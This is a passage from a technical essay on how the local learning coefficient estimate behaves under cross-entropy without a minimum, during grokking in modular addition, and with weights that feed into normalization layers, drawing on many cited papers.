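The estimate rises from about −1.8 to about −0.01 as the model's confidence grows from 90% to 99%. It crosses zero near p = 0.9925, reaches a maximum of about 0.005 and then declines toward zero. The estimate follows this path because g and h both become proportional to the loss, so the gradient terms shrink with the square of the loss, while the curvature term shrinks only in proportion to it. On a training plot, the curve would climb steeply and then flatten, and a procedure that looks for plateaus could mark the end of a stage. Without the gradient terms, the estimate would fall from 0.155 to 0.0025 over the same range of confidence.

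At p = 0.9, averaging the exact loss over the exact posterior gives about −1.95, so the quadratic approximation does not cause the result. The numbers depend on the settings, which come from a network trained with squared error and are used here only to give a realistic scale. At the language-model settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), λ̂ is −0.04 at p = 0.9 and 0.0006 at p = 0.99.

Given the equivalence with temperature, a researcher could in principle correct the estimate by raising nβ as the loss falls. The loss at p = 0.99 is about a tenth of the loss at p = 0.9, and increasing nβ tenfold at the later checkpoint gives −1.70, close to the earlier −1.79. But the sampler settings would then differ between checkpoints, and no single factor would be correct for a network whose examples have different margins.

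The model has no minimum at which λ is defined, so there is no true λ that these values could estimate inaccurately. The theory that Lau and colleagues rely on assumes a bounded set of weights with an optimal point in its interior, but here the loss is always lowest at the largest weight allowed.

### When the loss rounds to zero

On a computer this process eventually ends. Standard code for cross-entropy adds e^(−m) to 1, and when the margin m is large enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient with respect to the correct logit then become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this rounding of the sum from underflow,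 in which the exponential itself rounds to zero.

In the one-weight model, a margin of 5.5 corresponds to p = 0.996. If the sampler computed the loss in bfloat16, nearly every draw around the checkpoint at p = 0.999 would have a recorded loss of zero, so λ̂ would also be zero. Rounding can also affect training itself. In one run that Barron and colleagues trained without weight decay, the margin reached the 32-bit threshold around step 1,250, and the resulting spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected loss function, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. A sudden change in λ̂ at such a point would have a numerical cause, even though the network's behavior had really changed.

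### Negative estimates and localization

A negative λ̂ means that the average loss over the sampled weights is lower than the checkpoint's loss. Because cross-entropy cannot be negative, λ̂ cannot fall below −nβL(w*), which is −7.0 for the one-weight model at p = 0.9. With no pull toward the checkpoint, a long enough chain would approach that limit.

Lau and colleagues warn that negative estimates can occur away from a minimum, and also at a minimum if the sampling chain moves into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ. Smaller steps and shorter chains can leave the neighborhood under-explored, and a very large γ can overwhelm the loss gradient so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. In their experiments with image classifiers, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They report that these were rare and that removing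 them only widened the error bars.

The formula shows what a larger γ does. In the one-weight model at p = 0.9, raising γ from 13.3 to 133 changes λ̂ from −1.79 to −0.29, but no value of γ makes it positive. When the pull dominates in every direction,

λ̂ ≈ ( ½nβ Σ hᵢ − (nβ)²‖g‖² ) / γ

so γ sets the size of the estimate but not its sign. A network with many curved directions can have a positive λ̂ even where the slope is steep, which means that removing negative estimates does not remove the influence of the gradient. At the language-model settings, a gradient of norm 1 would subtract up to 4.7 from λ̂. The smallest change over a stage that Hoogland and colleagues report for that network is 1.57.

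Hoogland and colleagues recommend making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima. They detect escapes by plotting the running estimate within each chain. Their estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough. They find this surprising, because one would expect the chains to move toward lower loss, and leave a theoretical explanation as an open problem. They suggest that the procedure may be measuring the λ of some other function that has a critical point at the checkpoint.

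The formula gives a more modest explanation of the stability. A strong pull keeps the draws so close to the checkpoint that λ̂ depends mainly on the local gradient and curvature, so it is stable if they change smoothly. That stability does not make λ̂ an estimate of any λ. Subtracting the linear term gu from the loss would produce a function of the kind they suggest, and its estimate in the one-weight model at p = 0.9 would be 0.16. The standard estimator keeps that term, so it returns −1.8.

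### Losses that do have a minimum

Noisy labels can stop the weights from growing. If 10% of the examples in the one-weight model have the opposite label, the loss has a minimum at p = 0.9, where the model's confidence equals the proportion of correct labels. The curvature there is still 0.09, but the gradient is zero, so λ̂ settles at 0.16 and λ is 1/2. This happens only if the model cannot fit the wrong labels, because a network large enough to memorize them can separate the data again.

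The distinction also matters when researchers estimate λ on held-out data. Suppose all the training labels agree but 10% of the held-out labels are the opposite. As the weight grows, the model becomes overconfident on the held-out data, and the held-out loss rises more steeply with the weight. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the held-out estimate falls from 0.16 to −2.5, while the training estimate rises from −1.8 to −0.01.

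Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, found that the data affect weight growth in real image classifiers too. The weight norm rose sharply early in training when the labels were real. When the labels were shuffled, it stayed almost constant even though the weights still moved a long way. This result is only loosely related to the one-weight model, because most layers in these networks use batch normalization, which makes their outputs insensitive to the scale of the weights.

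Squared error has a minimum at finite weights even with a perfect fit, because overshooting a target increases the loss. For the loss ½(w − 1)², training ends at w = 1 with a curvature of 1, and λ̂ stays at 0.42. The regression transformer therefore cannot keep lowering its loss by enlarging its outputs. The language model uses cross-entropy, but the next word in a text is often uncertain, which keeps the average loss well above zero. Only the parts of the text it can predict almost perfectly should behave like separable data.

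Weight decay also lets training settle. Barron and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition with AdamW, a common optimizer that includes weight decay. With their corrected loss, the margins levelled off near 18, while margins kept rising in runs without weight decay on a related task. Where training settles, weight decay balances a cross-entropy gradient that is still nonzero, so this point is not a minimum of the cross-entropy alone.

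That gradient affects λ̂ if the sampler leaves out the penalty. Lau and colleagues left it out in their experiments with penalties of the form α‖w‖². With their smallest nonzero value, α = 0.01, the one-weight model would stop at p = 0.94. At nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, its estimate would be −0.65 if the sampled loss omitted the penalty and 0.13 if the sampled loss included it.

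## Modular addition, where the estimate follows the weight norm

In some small networks, the weight norm falls at about the time a new mechanism takes over, so it is hard to tell what makes λ̂ change. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 53, 50 + 10 = 7. There are p² questions, or 2,809 for p = 53. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon answers all the training questions correctly but fails most of the test questions. Much later, its test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

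The late rise comes from a real mechanism. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer and found that it adds numbers by representing them as waves of a few frequencies and combining the waves with trigonometric identities. The mechanism forms gradually before test accuracy jumps. They also found that each phase of the process coincided with a bend in the weight norm curve, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or other regularization.

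### The weight norm during grokking

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay through the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held at various values. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a threshold, while test loss was lowest in a middle range. A network that starts above this range quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits only the training data. The training loss is almost flat there, so most of the remaining change in the weights comes from weight decay, which slowly shrinks them until they reach the range where test loss is low.

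If weight decay acts alone, the norm shrinks exponentially and the delay between memorization and generalization is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this relation over roughly two orders of magnitude in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. At the settings of their main run, decay alone would halve the norm about every 700 steps. The norm in that run rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and dropped below its initial value as the network generalized. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was also lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs that had a delay.

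A fall in the norm may speed up grokking without being necessary for it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained networks normally. For p = 59, the average norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of questions used for training rose from 30% to 65%. They then held the norm at chosen multiples of its usual value by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks still grokked, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their fitted curve, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubles the delay.

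### Two curves that match the test loss

Stan van Wingerden estimated λ̂ throughout the training of a small grokking network. The estimate used only the training data, yet its curve closely followed the test loss. Singular learning theory gives some reason to expect a connection, because the expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner with n examples is approximately λ/n. But van Wingerden pointed out that gradient descent is not Bayesian learning and that test loss is not quite the error that λ/n approximates.

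A commenter asked how well simpler quantities, such as the L2 norm of the weights, would predict the test loss, and repeated the training with nearly the same settings. The commenter used full batches and half the questions so that the network would grok faster and more consistently. In several runs, the weight norm also followed the test loss. Van Wingerden made a similar plot and concluded that λ̂ and the norm measure nearly the same thing in this setup, though not in general.

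The commenter was not surprised, since the training of such a small model contains little information and many measures could probably capture it. This seriously limits what the match can show, because the test loss mostly rises once and falls once, and any quantity that turns at about the same time will appear to track it.

### What could make them move together

The norm could change λ̂ directly. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the curvature at a minimum is a² + b², the squared weight norm. λ̂ therefore depends only on the norm, while λ is always 1/2.

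This effect can be stronger in modular addition because many weights affect only a few examples. The input usually has a separate slot for each value of a and each value of b, so a weight attached to a = 7 affects only one example in 53. If the two-weight network were active on only one example in 53, averaging over all examples would divide the loss's curvature by 53. With the sampler settings Cullen and colleagues used for modular addition (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), reducing the squared norm from 4.25 to 2 would then lower λ̂ from 0.16 to 0.09 without changing the network's outputs.

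Alternatively, the generalizing solution may be simpler, and its simplicity may explain both the low λ̂ and the small norm. A participant in the discussion of van Wingerden's result gave this as a best guess when someone asked what was causing what, but knew of no general theoretical link between the two quantities. In the free energy, λ multiplies log n, whereas a Gaussian prior on the weights contributes a term that depends on their norm but does not grow with n. The two quantities can also move in opposite directions, as in the regression transformer, whose norm rises late in training while λ̂ falls. The guess resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, which *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarizes. In that explanation, a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit reach the same training loss, but the generalizing one needs a smaller norm, so weight decay eventually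 favors it.

Weight decay could also lower both quantities without a simpler mechanism. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves that training with very weak decay has two phases. The weights first go where they would have gone without decay, to a set of points where the slope of the loss is zero. They then drift slowly within that set toward a smaller norm. This drift can reduce curvature and shrink unneeded weights, which would lower λ̂ whether or not the network had begun to generalize. One participant in the discussion recalled that a simple account based on regularization seemed sufficient to explain the training dynamics without singular learning theory.

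A network that can only memorize would help separate these last two explanations. If it kept training under weight decay after fitting its data, and λ̂ fell along with the norm, generalization could not have caused the fall.

### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

The growth of λ̂ with the modulus p is the best evidence that it reflects more than the norm. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained networks on modular addition for five primes and estimated λ̂ at the end of training. For networks that generalized, λ̂ was very close to linear in p, with a slope about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler may be exploring solutions that contain two circuits.

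For comparison, networks of the same design were trained on a random operation, a table of random answers in which the order of the two inputs does not matter. These networks had to memorize the answers. Their λ̂ grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it was almost exactly the number of memorized answers plus a constant. We would expect this if λ̂ measured the information in the solution, because the number of table entries grows as p², while the rule for addition needs only a representation of each of the p numbers.

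The evidence is limited because the two sets of networks learned different tasks, and the range of p that Panickssery and Vaintrob considered most reliable for memorization overlaps with their primes only between 23 and 25. The comparison also does not hold the weight norm fixed. In the networks of Truong and colleagues, the norm at grokking grew from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97, so its square grew by a factor of 2.5 while p grew by a factor of 3.3. An estimate that followed the squared norm would therefore also increase with p, but more slowly than Panickssery and Vaintrob found. The norm does not obviously explain why λ̂ would match the number of memorized answers.

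The number of circuits, by contrast, had little effect on the estimate. At the largest prime, runs learned between 4 and 7 circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of one another. Panickssery and Vaintrob argue that singular learning theory predicts this when several circuits can each do the task. If they are right, a network could acquire another working circuit with hardly any change in λ̂.

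They also estimated λ̂ at 25 checkpoints during training, and it again tracked the test loss. Since early checkpoints are not minima, they restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient. Sliding downhill made λ̂ negative in the one-weight classifier, and this restriction prevents it. A reader objected that the early rise in λ̂ might still come from the falling training loss. The restriction does not rule that out, because curvature can also change as the loss falls.

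Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, repeated the modular-addition experiment with 500 networks at p = 53. Of these, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated λ̂ before and after each transition. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long the network took to grok.

Lakkapragada's other experiments used different sampler settings, so their estimates are not comparable with the ones for modular addition. The modular addition experiments used a γ of 5 and 500 steps of size 0.003 per chain. Experiments on a set of autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, used a γ of 1 and 2,000 steps of size 0.00001 per chain. The product of step size and number of steps, which determines how fully a chain explores shallow directions, was 75 times larger for modular addition.

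### The formulas of Cullen and colleagues

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in a network simple enough to analyze. It has two layers and K hidden units, each of which squares its input, and it trains on squared error. They model memorization as a state in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and the second layer does all the fitting. When K is at least 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², this gives

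p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

For a generalizing solution, they obtain

λ = K_eff · (3p − 1)/2

where K_eff is the number of active hidden units, meaning those with at least one nonzero output weight. Each active unit has 3p weights. One direction drops out because multiplying a unit's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α² changes nothing.

These are the values for p = 53 and K = 1,024, the size of their main example.

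| Solution | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, 35 active units | 2,765 |
| Generalizing, 343 active units | 27,097 |
| Generalizing, all 1,024 units active | 80,896 |

The formulas alone do not predict that λ falls when the network groks. λ is certain to fall only if at most 35 units stay active, and it cannot fall if more than 343 do. The formula's value for 1,024 active units is also too high. At a minimum of this kind, λ is half the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the outputs. The complete addition table has 53³ = 148,877 outputs, so λ can be at most about 74,400. The formula gives a higher value because it assumes inputs varied enough to reveal every change in the network's quadratic function, and pairs of numbers in separate slots are not that varied.

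The number of active units, K_eff, also links λ to weight decay. A unit stops counting toward K_eff when its output weights reach zero, and shrinking those weights also lowers the norm. As with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ̂ can fall gradually while the weights shrink, although K_eff and the exact λ stay the same until the weights reach zero.

Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ was linear in p and proportional to K. For the generalizing formula to fit, the number of active units would have to grow in proportion to the width, and they conclude that a wide network is not just a small solution with idle units added. However, the upper bound for memorization, pK/2, is also linear in p and proportional to K, so the scaling alone could not distinguish a generalizing network from a memorizing one. This scaling also differs from the result of Panickssery and Vaintrob, whose larger networks had only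 slightly higher estimates.

To follow grokking over time, Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the questions for 100,000 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs. λ̂ closely mirrored the loss on the remaining questions (the validation loss). This held for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Higher learning rates gave shorter delays and lower peaks in λ̂. Cullen and colleagues suggest that fast training avoids sharp regions with a high λ, but say this is an interpretation, not a result derived from the theory.

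The sampler's settings were the same in every run, so changes in the settings cannot explain these curves. The chains were short, with 100 discarded steps and 600 recorded ones at a step size of 0.0001. By the formula for a chain of finite length, a direction with curvature 0.1 reaches only 43% of its full contribution by the last step. This makes λ̂ more sensitive to anything that makes the loss steeper or flatter overall. The baseline runs used weight decay, and with weight decay all three explanations predict much the same curve.

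### Grokking while the norm rises

The explanations make different predictions when a network groks without a fall in its norm. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay, and it grokked while its norm increased. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks without weight decay also generalized on modular tasks while their norms rose continuously. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay, so whether regularization is necessary depends on the setup.

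Golechha (2024, *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*) forced the weight norm upward during grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network had three layers of width 200 and trained on 1,000 images. Following Liu and colleagues, Golechha multiplied the initial weights by 8 to delay generalization. In the ordinary run, the norm fell as the network generalized. Golechha then subtracted δ‖w‖² from the loss to reward larger weights. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network still grokked, and its norm kept rising.

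Such a small δ can matter because the AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the training gradient has almost vanished, the reward pushes each weight outward by 0.04 times its value per unit of learning rate, while weight decay, which Golechha kept at 0.01, pulls it inward by only 0.01 times its value.

No one appears to have published λ̂ for a run of this kind. Golechha measured how much the network's output changes when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero, and reports that this measure still matched generalization when the norm was rising. This suggests that generalizing networks can be more robust to perturbation even at a large norm. It doesn't show how λ̂ would behave, because setting a weight to zero is a larger change when the weight is larger, whereas the γ term keeps the sampler within a fixed absolute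 distance of its starting point.

The table gives the expected behavior of λ̂ at the moment of generalization in two experiments. One holds the norm fixed, as Truong and colleagues did. The other uses squared error and no weight decay, as Kumar and colleagues did, so the norm rises.

| Explanation for the usual fall in λ̂ | Norm held fixed | Norm rising, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller norm lowers it | Little change | Rise |
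| The simpler solution lowers it | Fall | Fall |
| Weight decay lowers it | Possible fall | No fall |

The run with a rising norm distinguishes between the explanations better than a run with a fixed norm, where the relative size of the layers can still change and affect λ̂. If λ̂ fell as the norm rose and the network generalized, neither a shrinking norm nor weight decay could have caused the fall. If λ̂ rose with the norm, the match between λ̂ and test loss in van Wingerden's experiment would probably depend on the norm.

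Golechha's text describes a cross-entropy loss, but the listed settings give squared error, and the choice affects how to interpret a fall in λ̂. With cross-entropy, growing weights can lower λ̂ by shrinking the loss, so a fall would again have two possible causes. Squared error avoids this problem, but a fall could still come from lower curvature rather than a lower λ. Repeating the estimate over a range of γ and nβ would help distinguish these causes. Panickssery and Vaintrob's code can already train networks that grok without weight regularization and estimate λ̂ at their checkpoints, so the measurement would need little new work.

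## Weights that feed into a normalization layer

In modular addition, the weight norm usually changes while the network is changing what it computes. With a normalization layer, the norm can change on its own, because the weights feeding into the layer can be scaled up or down without affecting any output. Scaling them still changes λ̂. Normalization also lowers λ itself by a fixed amount, which is easy to confuse with this change in λ̂.

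### What the layers compute

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which standardizes the activations that a layer produces for a single input. For d activations with mean x̄ and variance v, the i-th output is

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = aᵢ · (xᵢ − x̄) / √(v + δ) + bᵢ

The gain aᵢ and bias bᵢ are learned, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square:

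RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = aᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + δ)

With gains of 1 and bᵢ and δ set to zero, LayerNorm turns (1, 1, 3, 3) into (−1, −1, 1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.45, 0.45, 1.34, 1.34). Multiplying the input by 10 changes neither output. This insensitivity to scale affects the weights before the layer. LayerNorm's outputs also sum to zero for every input, which affects the weights after it.

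### Why larger weights look flatter

Let W be a block of weights whose overall scale a normalization layer removes, so that L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c. A perturbation u of the enlarged weights then satisfies

L(cW + u) = L(W + u/c)

A perturbation has the same effect at cW as one c times smaller has at W, so the gradient at cW is 1/c of the gradient at W, and the curvature is 1/c² of the curvature at W. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) state both rules in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*. Doubling the norm therefore reduces the curvature to a quarter. The matrix that Ba and colleagues derived gives the same result, because it contains two factors of the normalizing scale, although they wrote that the curvature halves.

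Doubling the norm therefore reduces a curvature from 10 to 2.5. The table shows how much such a direction contributes to λ̂ under the quadratic formula, at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their two networks.

| Weight norm | Curvature | Language model (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100) | Regression transformer (nβ = 66.7, γ = 13.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Original | 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
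| Doubled | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Quadrupled | 0.625 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The function is the same in every row. So is λ, for the same reason as in the rescaled ReLU networks.

The effect holds even without the quadratic approximation. If the sampler varies only W, substituting w = cw′ into the localized posterior shows that sampling around cW with localization strength γ and SGLD step size η is exactly equivalent to sampling around W with strength c²γ and step size η/c². So after the norm of W doubles, a language-model estimate with γ = 100 is the same as one made before the doubling with γ = 400 and a quarter of the step size.

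When the pull dominates, the gradient's and curvature's contributions to λ̂ both shrink by a factor of c². The estimate therefore moves toward zero as the norm grows, whether it is positive or negative.

Lyu and colleagues avoid the same problem by rescaling the weights to norm 1 before measuring sharpness, which they define as the largest curvature of the loss. The equivalent correction for λ̂ is to keep γ‖W‖² constant across checkpoints and make the step size proportional to ‖W‖². This correction is exact for a block whose scale has no effect, but it would introduce errors for other weights.

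### How the norm changes during training

The weights W that feed into a normalization layer tend to grow during training. Scaling W doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W and each gradient step makes W slightly longer. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes how this growth continues without limit at a fixed learning rate unless weight decay balances it. With weight decay, the norm settles at a value that depends on the learning rate, and it drifts toward a new value after each drop in the rate.

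In plain gradient descent with learning rate r and weight decay k, each gradient step adds r²G²/‖W‖² to the squared norm, where G is the size of the gradient at norm 1, and decay removes about 2rk‖W‖². The two balance when ‖W‖⁴ = rG²/(2k). If G stays the same, a tenfold drop in the learning rate eventually reduces ‖W‖² by a factor of about 3.2 and increases the curvature by the same factor. A direction with curvature 10 would then contribute 0.44 to the language-model estimate instead of 0.34, even if the direction of the weights never changed.

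Strong weight decay can have a much larger effect. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) showed in *Weight-norm Criticality* that the 1/c² rule also holds for one scale-invariant block within a larger network. The curvature within the other weights stays the same, and the terms that couple the two groups scale by 1/c. They tested this by multiplying only the scale-invariant weights of a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, by various factors. The largest curvature in the network rose rapidly as these weights shrank, consistent with the lower bound they had derived.

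They also trained a three-layer network with batch normalization to learn the function x₁ + 2x₂. The largest curvature among its scale-invariant weights began below that of the other weights and ended far above it. Unlike the ResNet test, this experiment does not separate the effect of the shrinking norm from that of changes in the weights' direction. Training becomes unstable if the curvature grows too large for the learning rate. In their 187-million-weight transformer, stronger weight decay produced more frequent spikes in the loss.

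### Where the invariance holds in a transformer

The argument requires a normalization layer after the weights, with nothing else added in between. Most current transformers use the opposite arrangement, called pre-norm. Each attention or feed-forward block normalizes its input, then adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from block to block. Ba and colleagues pointed out that normalizing only the input to a set of weights does not make the scale of those weights irrelevant.

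In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identify several parts of a transformer that break the invariance. Rescaling one block's output changes its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. Rescaling the token embeddings changes the starting point of that stream, and rescaling the final layer changes the logits and so the confidence of every prediction. In ordinary attention, larger query and key weights make the attention pattern sharper. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) describes a version of the language model BERT with exact invariance, which required replacing the softmax in attention with a ReLU followed by a normalization.

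There are two important exceptions. Some transformers use QK-norm, which normalizes the outputs of the query and key matrices. As *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) notes, the loss is then exactly invariant to the scale of either matrix. The second exception is the group made up of the embeddings and every weight and bias that writes to the residual stream. Multiplying the whole group by c multiplies the stream by c, but every normalization layer removes the factor, so the outputs stay the same. This holds in a pre-norm transformer with a final normalization layer and a separate output matrix. If the output matrix shares its weights with the embeddings, the logits grow too.

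Even in these cases, the constant δ prevents exact scale invariance, although adding a constant to all of LayerNorm's inputs still leaves its output unchanged, as *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the value used there, the deviation is negligible when the activations have a variance near 1. When the variance is also 10⁻⁶, the normalized values are about 30% smaller than they would be without δ. The invariance also requires the whole weight matrix to grow by the same factor, because scaling a single row changes the function.

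Language models can have very different weight norms with little effect on the loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight model with weight decay and another without it, adjusting the second model's learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm matched the first model's. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 difference that typically came from changing only the random initialization. The adjusted learning rate reached about 0.04, compared with a usual peak of 0.0018, which implies that the second model's weight norms were roughly 20 times as large as the first's. If the loss were exactly invariant to the scale of the weights, the curvatures would differ by a factor of about 400, and so would λ̂ wherever the pull dominates.

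Nobody appears to have estimated λ̂ for these runs, and the similar loss curves don't establish that the 1/c² rule applies. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues fixed the gains of the RMSNorm layers, which makes the network more nearly scale-invariant, the curves matched less well. They conclude that the match must depend partly on training dynamics. Growth in most transformer weights therefore probably lowers λ̂, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

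### The reduction of m/2

Normalization can also change λ itself. Chun (2026) proved in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* that placing LayerNorm before a linear layer with m outputs lowers that layer's λ by exactly m/2, while RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. The theorem applies to a layer y = Wx with d inputs, trained with squared error on targets produced by a fixed matrix W* of the same shape.

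1. The loss depends on W only through (W − W*)x. It equals ‖(W − W*)Σ^(1/2)‖², where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs.
2. If the inputs span only s of the d dimensions, one can add to W any matrix U for which Ux = 0 on every input, without changing the loss. There are m(d − s) independent directions of this kind.
3. In the remaining ms directions the loss is quadratic with positive curvature. Each contributes 1/2, so λ = ms/2.

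Without normalization, the inputs generally span all d dimensions and λ = md/2. LayerNorm's outputs sum to zero, so they lie in a hyperplane of d − 1 dimensions, and λ falls by m/2. With the normalized input (−1, −1, 1, 1), for example, adding the same number k to all four weights of one output changes that output by −k − k + k + k = 0. Each of the m outputs has one such flat direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also confines the inputs to a sphere, but the sphere still spans the hyperplane, so λ falls no further. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a sphere that spans all d dimensions, so λ stays at md/2.

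In Chun's setting, this reduction exists before training and stays constant throughout. It can make two architectures differ in λ, but it cannot by itself produce a rise or fall between two checkpoints of one network. By contrast, growth in the weights before a normalization layer changes λ̂ between checkpoints without changing λ.

### Chun's experiments

Chun tested the theorem on single linear layers, using 2,000 Gaussian inputs and versions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm without learned gains or biases. For each configuration, Chun took the median over five random seeds. The localization was weak, with γ equal to 2 divided by the number of weights, so its pull should have had little effect.

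With four outputs, LayerNorm lowered λ̂ by about 2.0 whether the layer had 6, 10, 14 or 18 inputs. With 12 inputs and m outputs, the reduction was consistent with m/2 as m rose from 2 to 8, though it became noisier. RMSNorm made almost no difference in any of these tests. At 10 outputs, the median reduction was 3.68 ± 2.07, below the predicted 5, and the seeds clustered near 3 and between 7 and 8. Chun treats this as a failure of the estimator. The reduction is a small difference between two large numbers, λ = 60 without LayerNorm and 55 with it, so a 3% error in either estimate would shift it by almost 2.

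A further experiment placed the inputs of a layer with d = 5 and m = 4 on surfaces of different shapes. λ̂ was 12.05 for unrestricted inputs, between 11.90 and 12.11 for three curved surfaces, and 9.94 for a flat hyperplane. The difference of 2.11 between unrestricted inputs and the hyperplane agrees with the theorem, which predicts 2 with or without a bias. The individual values don't fit the layer as described, which has 20 weights and no bias and should have λ = 10 for unrestricted inputs and 8 for the hyperplane. With a bias, the values would be 12 and 10, so these runs presumably included one.

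Chun added a bump of height A to the hyperplane, and λ̂ rose gradually with A, although in theory any bend in the surface should restore the full λ at once. With a wide bump, λ̂ rose by 0.04 at A = 0.1, 0.60 at A = 0.5 and 1.77 at A = 2. With a narrow bump, which affected few of the inputs, it rose by only 0.33 at A = 2. The bump lets the data constrain the weights in a new direction, but the curvature in that direction is small when A is small.

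The reduction would be harder to see at the language-model settings, where removing four directions with curvature 1 would lower the estimate by 0.36 instead of 2.

### Learned biases and deeper networks

Practical LayerNorm layers have learned gains and biases. With gains aᵢ, the flat direction for each output changes its weights in proportion to 1/aᵢ instead of equally. A learned bias can move the hyperplane away from the origin. Moving W along the flat direction then adds a constant to the output, which the next layer's bias has to cancel. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) prove in *Flat oceans* that with this compensation the m directions remain exactly flat at any distance.

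Another of Chun's experiments shows the role of the bias. The components of each input summed to 1, as the outputs of a softmax do, so the inputs lay in a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. The measured reduction was −0.24 for a layer without a bias, where the prediction was 0, and 2.26 for a layer with one, where the prediction was 2.

This matters for weight-refined estimates that vary only W. LayerNorm's biases usually start at zero, so the reduction of m/2 is present at first. If training moves the hyperplane off the origin, the exact weight-refined λ regains the full m/2, because the next layer's bias is held fixed and cannot compensate. λ̂ changes much less abruptly. For a layer with 256 inputs, gains of 1, an average bias of 0.05 and the loss ½‖y − y*‖², the curvature in each of the m affected directions is 0.64. Each direction would add 0.06 to the language-model estimate,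 although its contribution to λ has jumped from 0 to 1/2. Here the reduction does change during training, because a learned bias has changed which weights can compensate for one another.

Gains can also change the number of flat directions. A gain of zero makes one activation constant. The first zero gain only replaces the direction that LayerNorm had already removed, but each additional one removes another direction. This could happen in the regression transformer, where some gains collapse late in training.

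Chun conjectures that the reduction of m/2 holds for every normalized weight matrix in a deep network when the other weights are frozen, but neither proves nor tests this. The flat directions do exist at any depth, because a change to W that has no effect on its outputs cannot affect anything later in the network. However, it is uncertain how much they lower λ. For example, if later layers ignore one of the outputs, the loss is already flat in all of that output's weights, so LayerNorm has nothing left to remove.

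Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, confirmed the underlying geometry in large networks. They looked for the direction in which the final normalized activations vary least. In all nine LayerNorm transformers they tested, this direction matched the predicted one to four decimal places at random initialization. The predicted direction was absent in all five RMSNorm transformers. They measured activations, not the LLC, so the result supports the explanation for the reduction but does not measure its size.

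### LayerNorm after the weights

Chun also conjectured a reduction of m/2 when LayerNorm is applied to Wx and the inputs sum to 1. The predicted value was 2, but the estimate over five seeds was −0.92 ± 0.86. Chun attributes the mismatch to the estimator, which appears to be poorly calibrated for this loss, and leaves the conjecture open.

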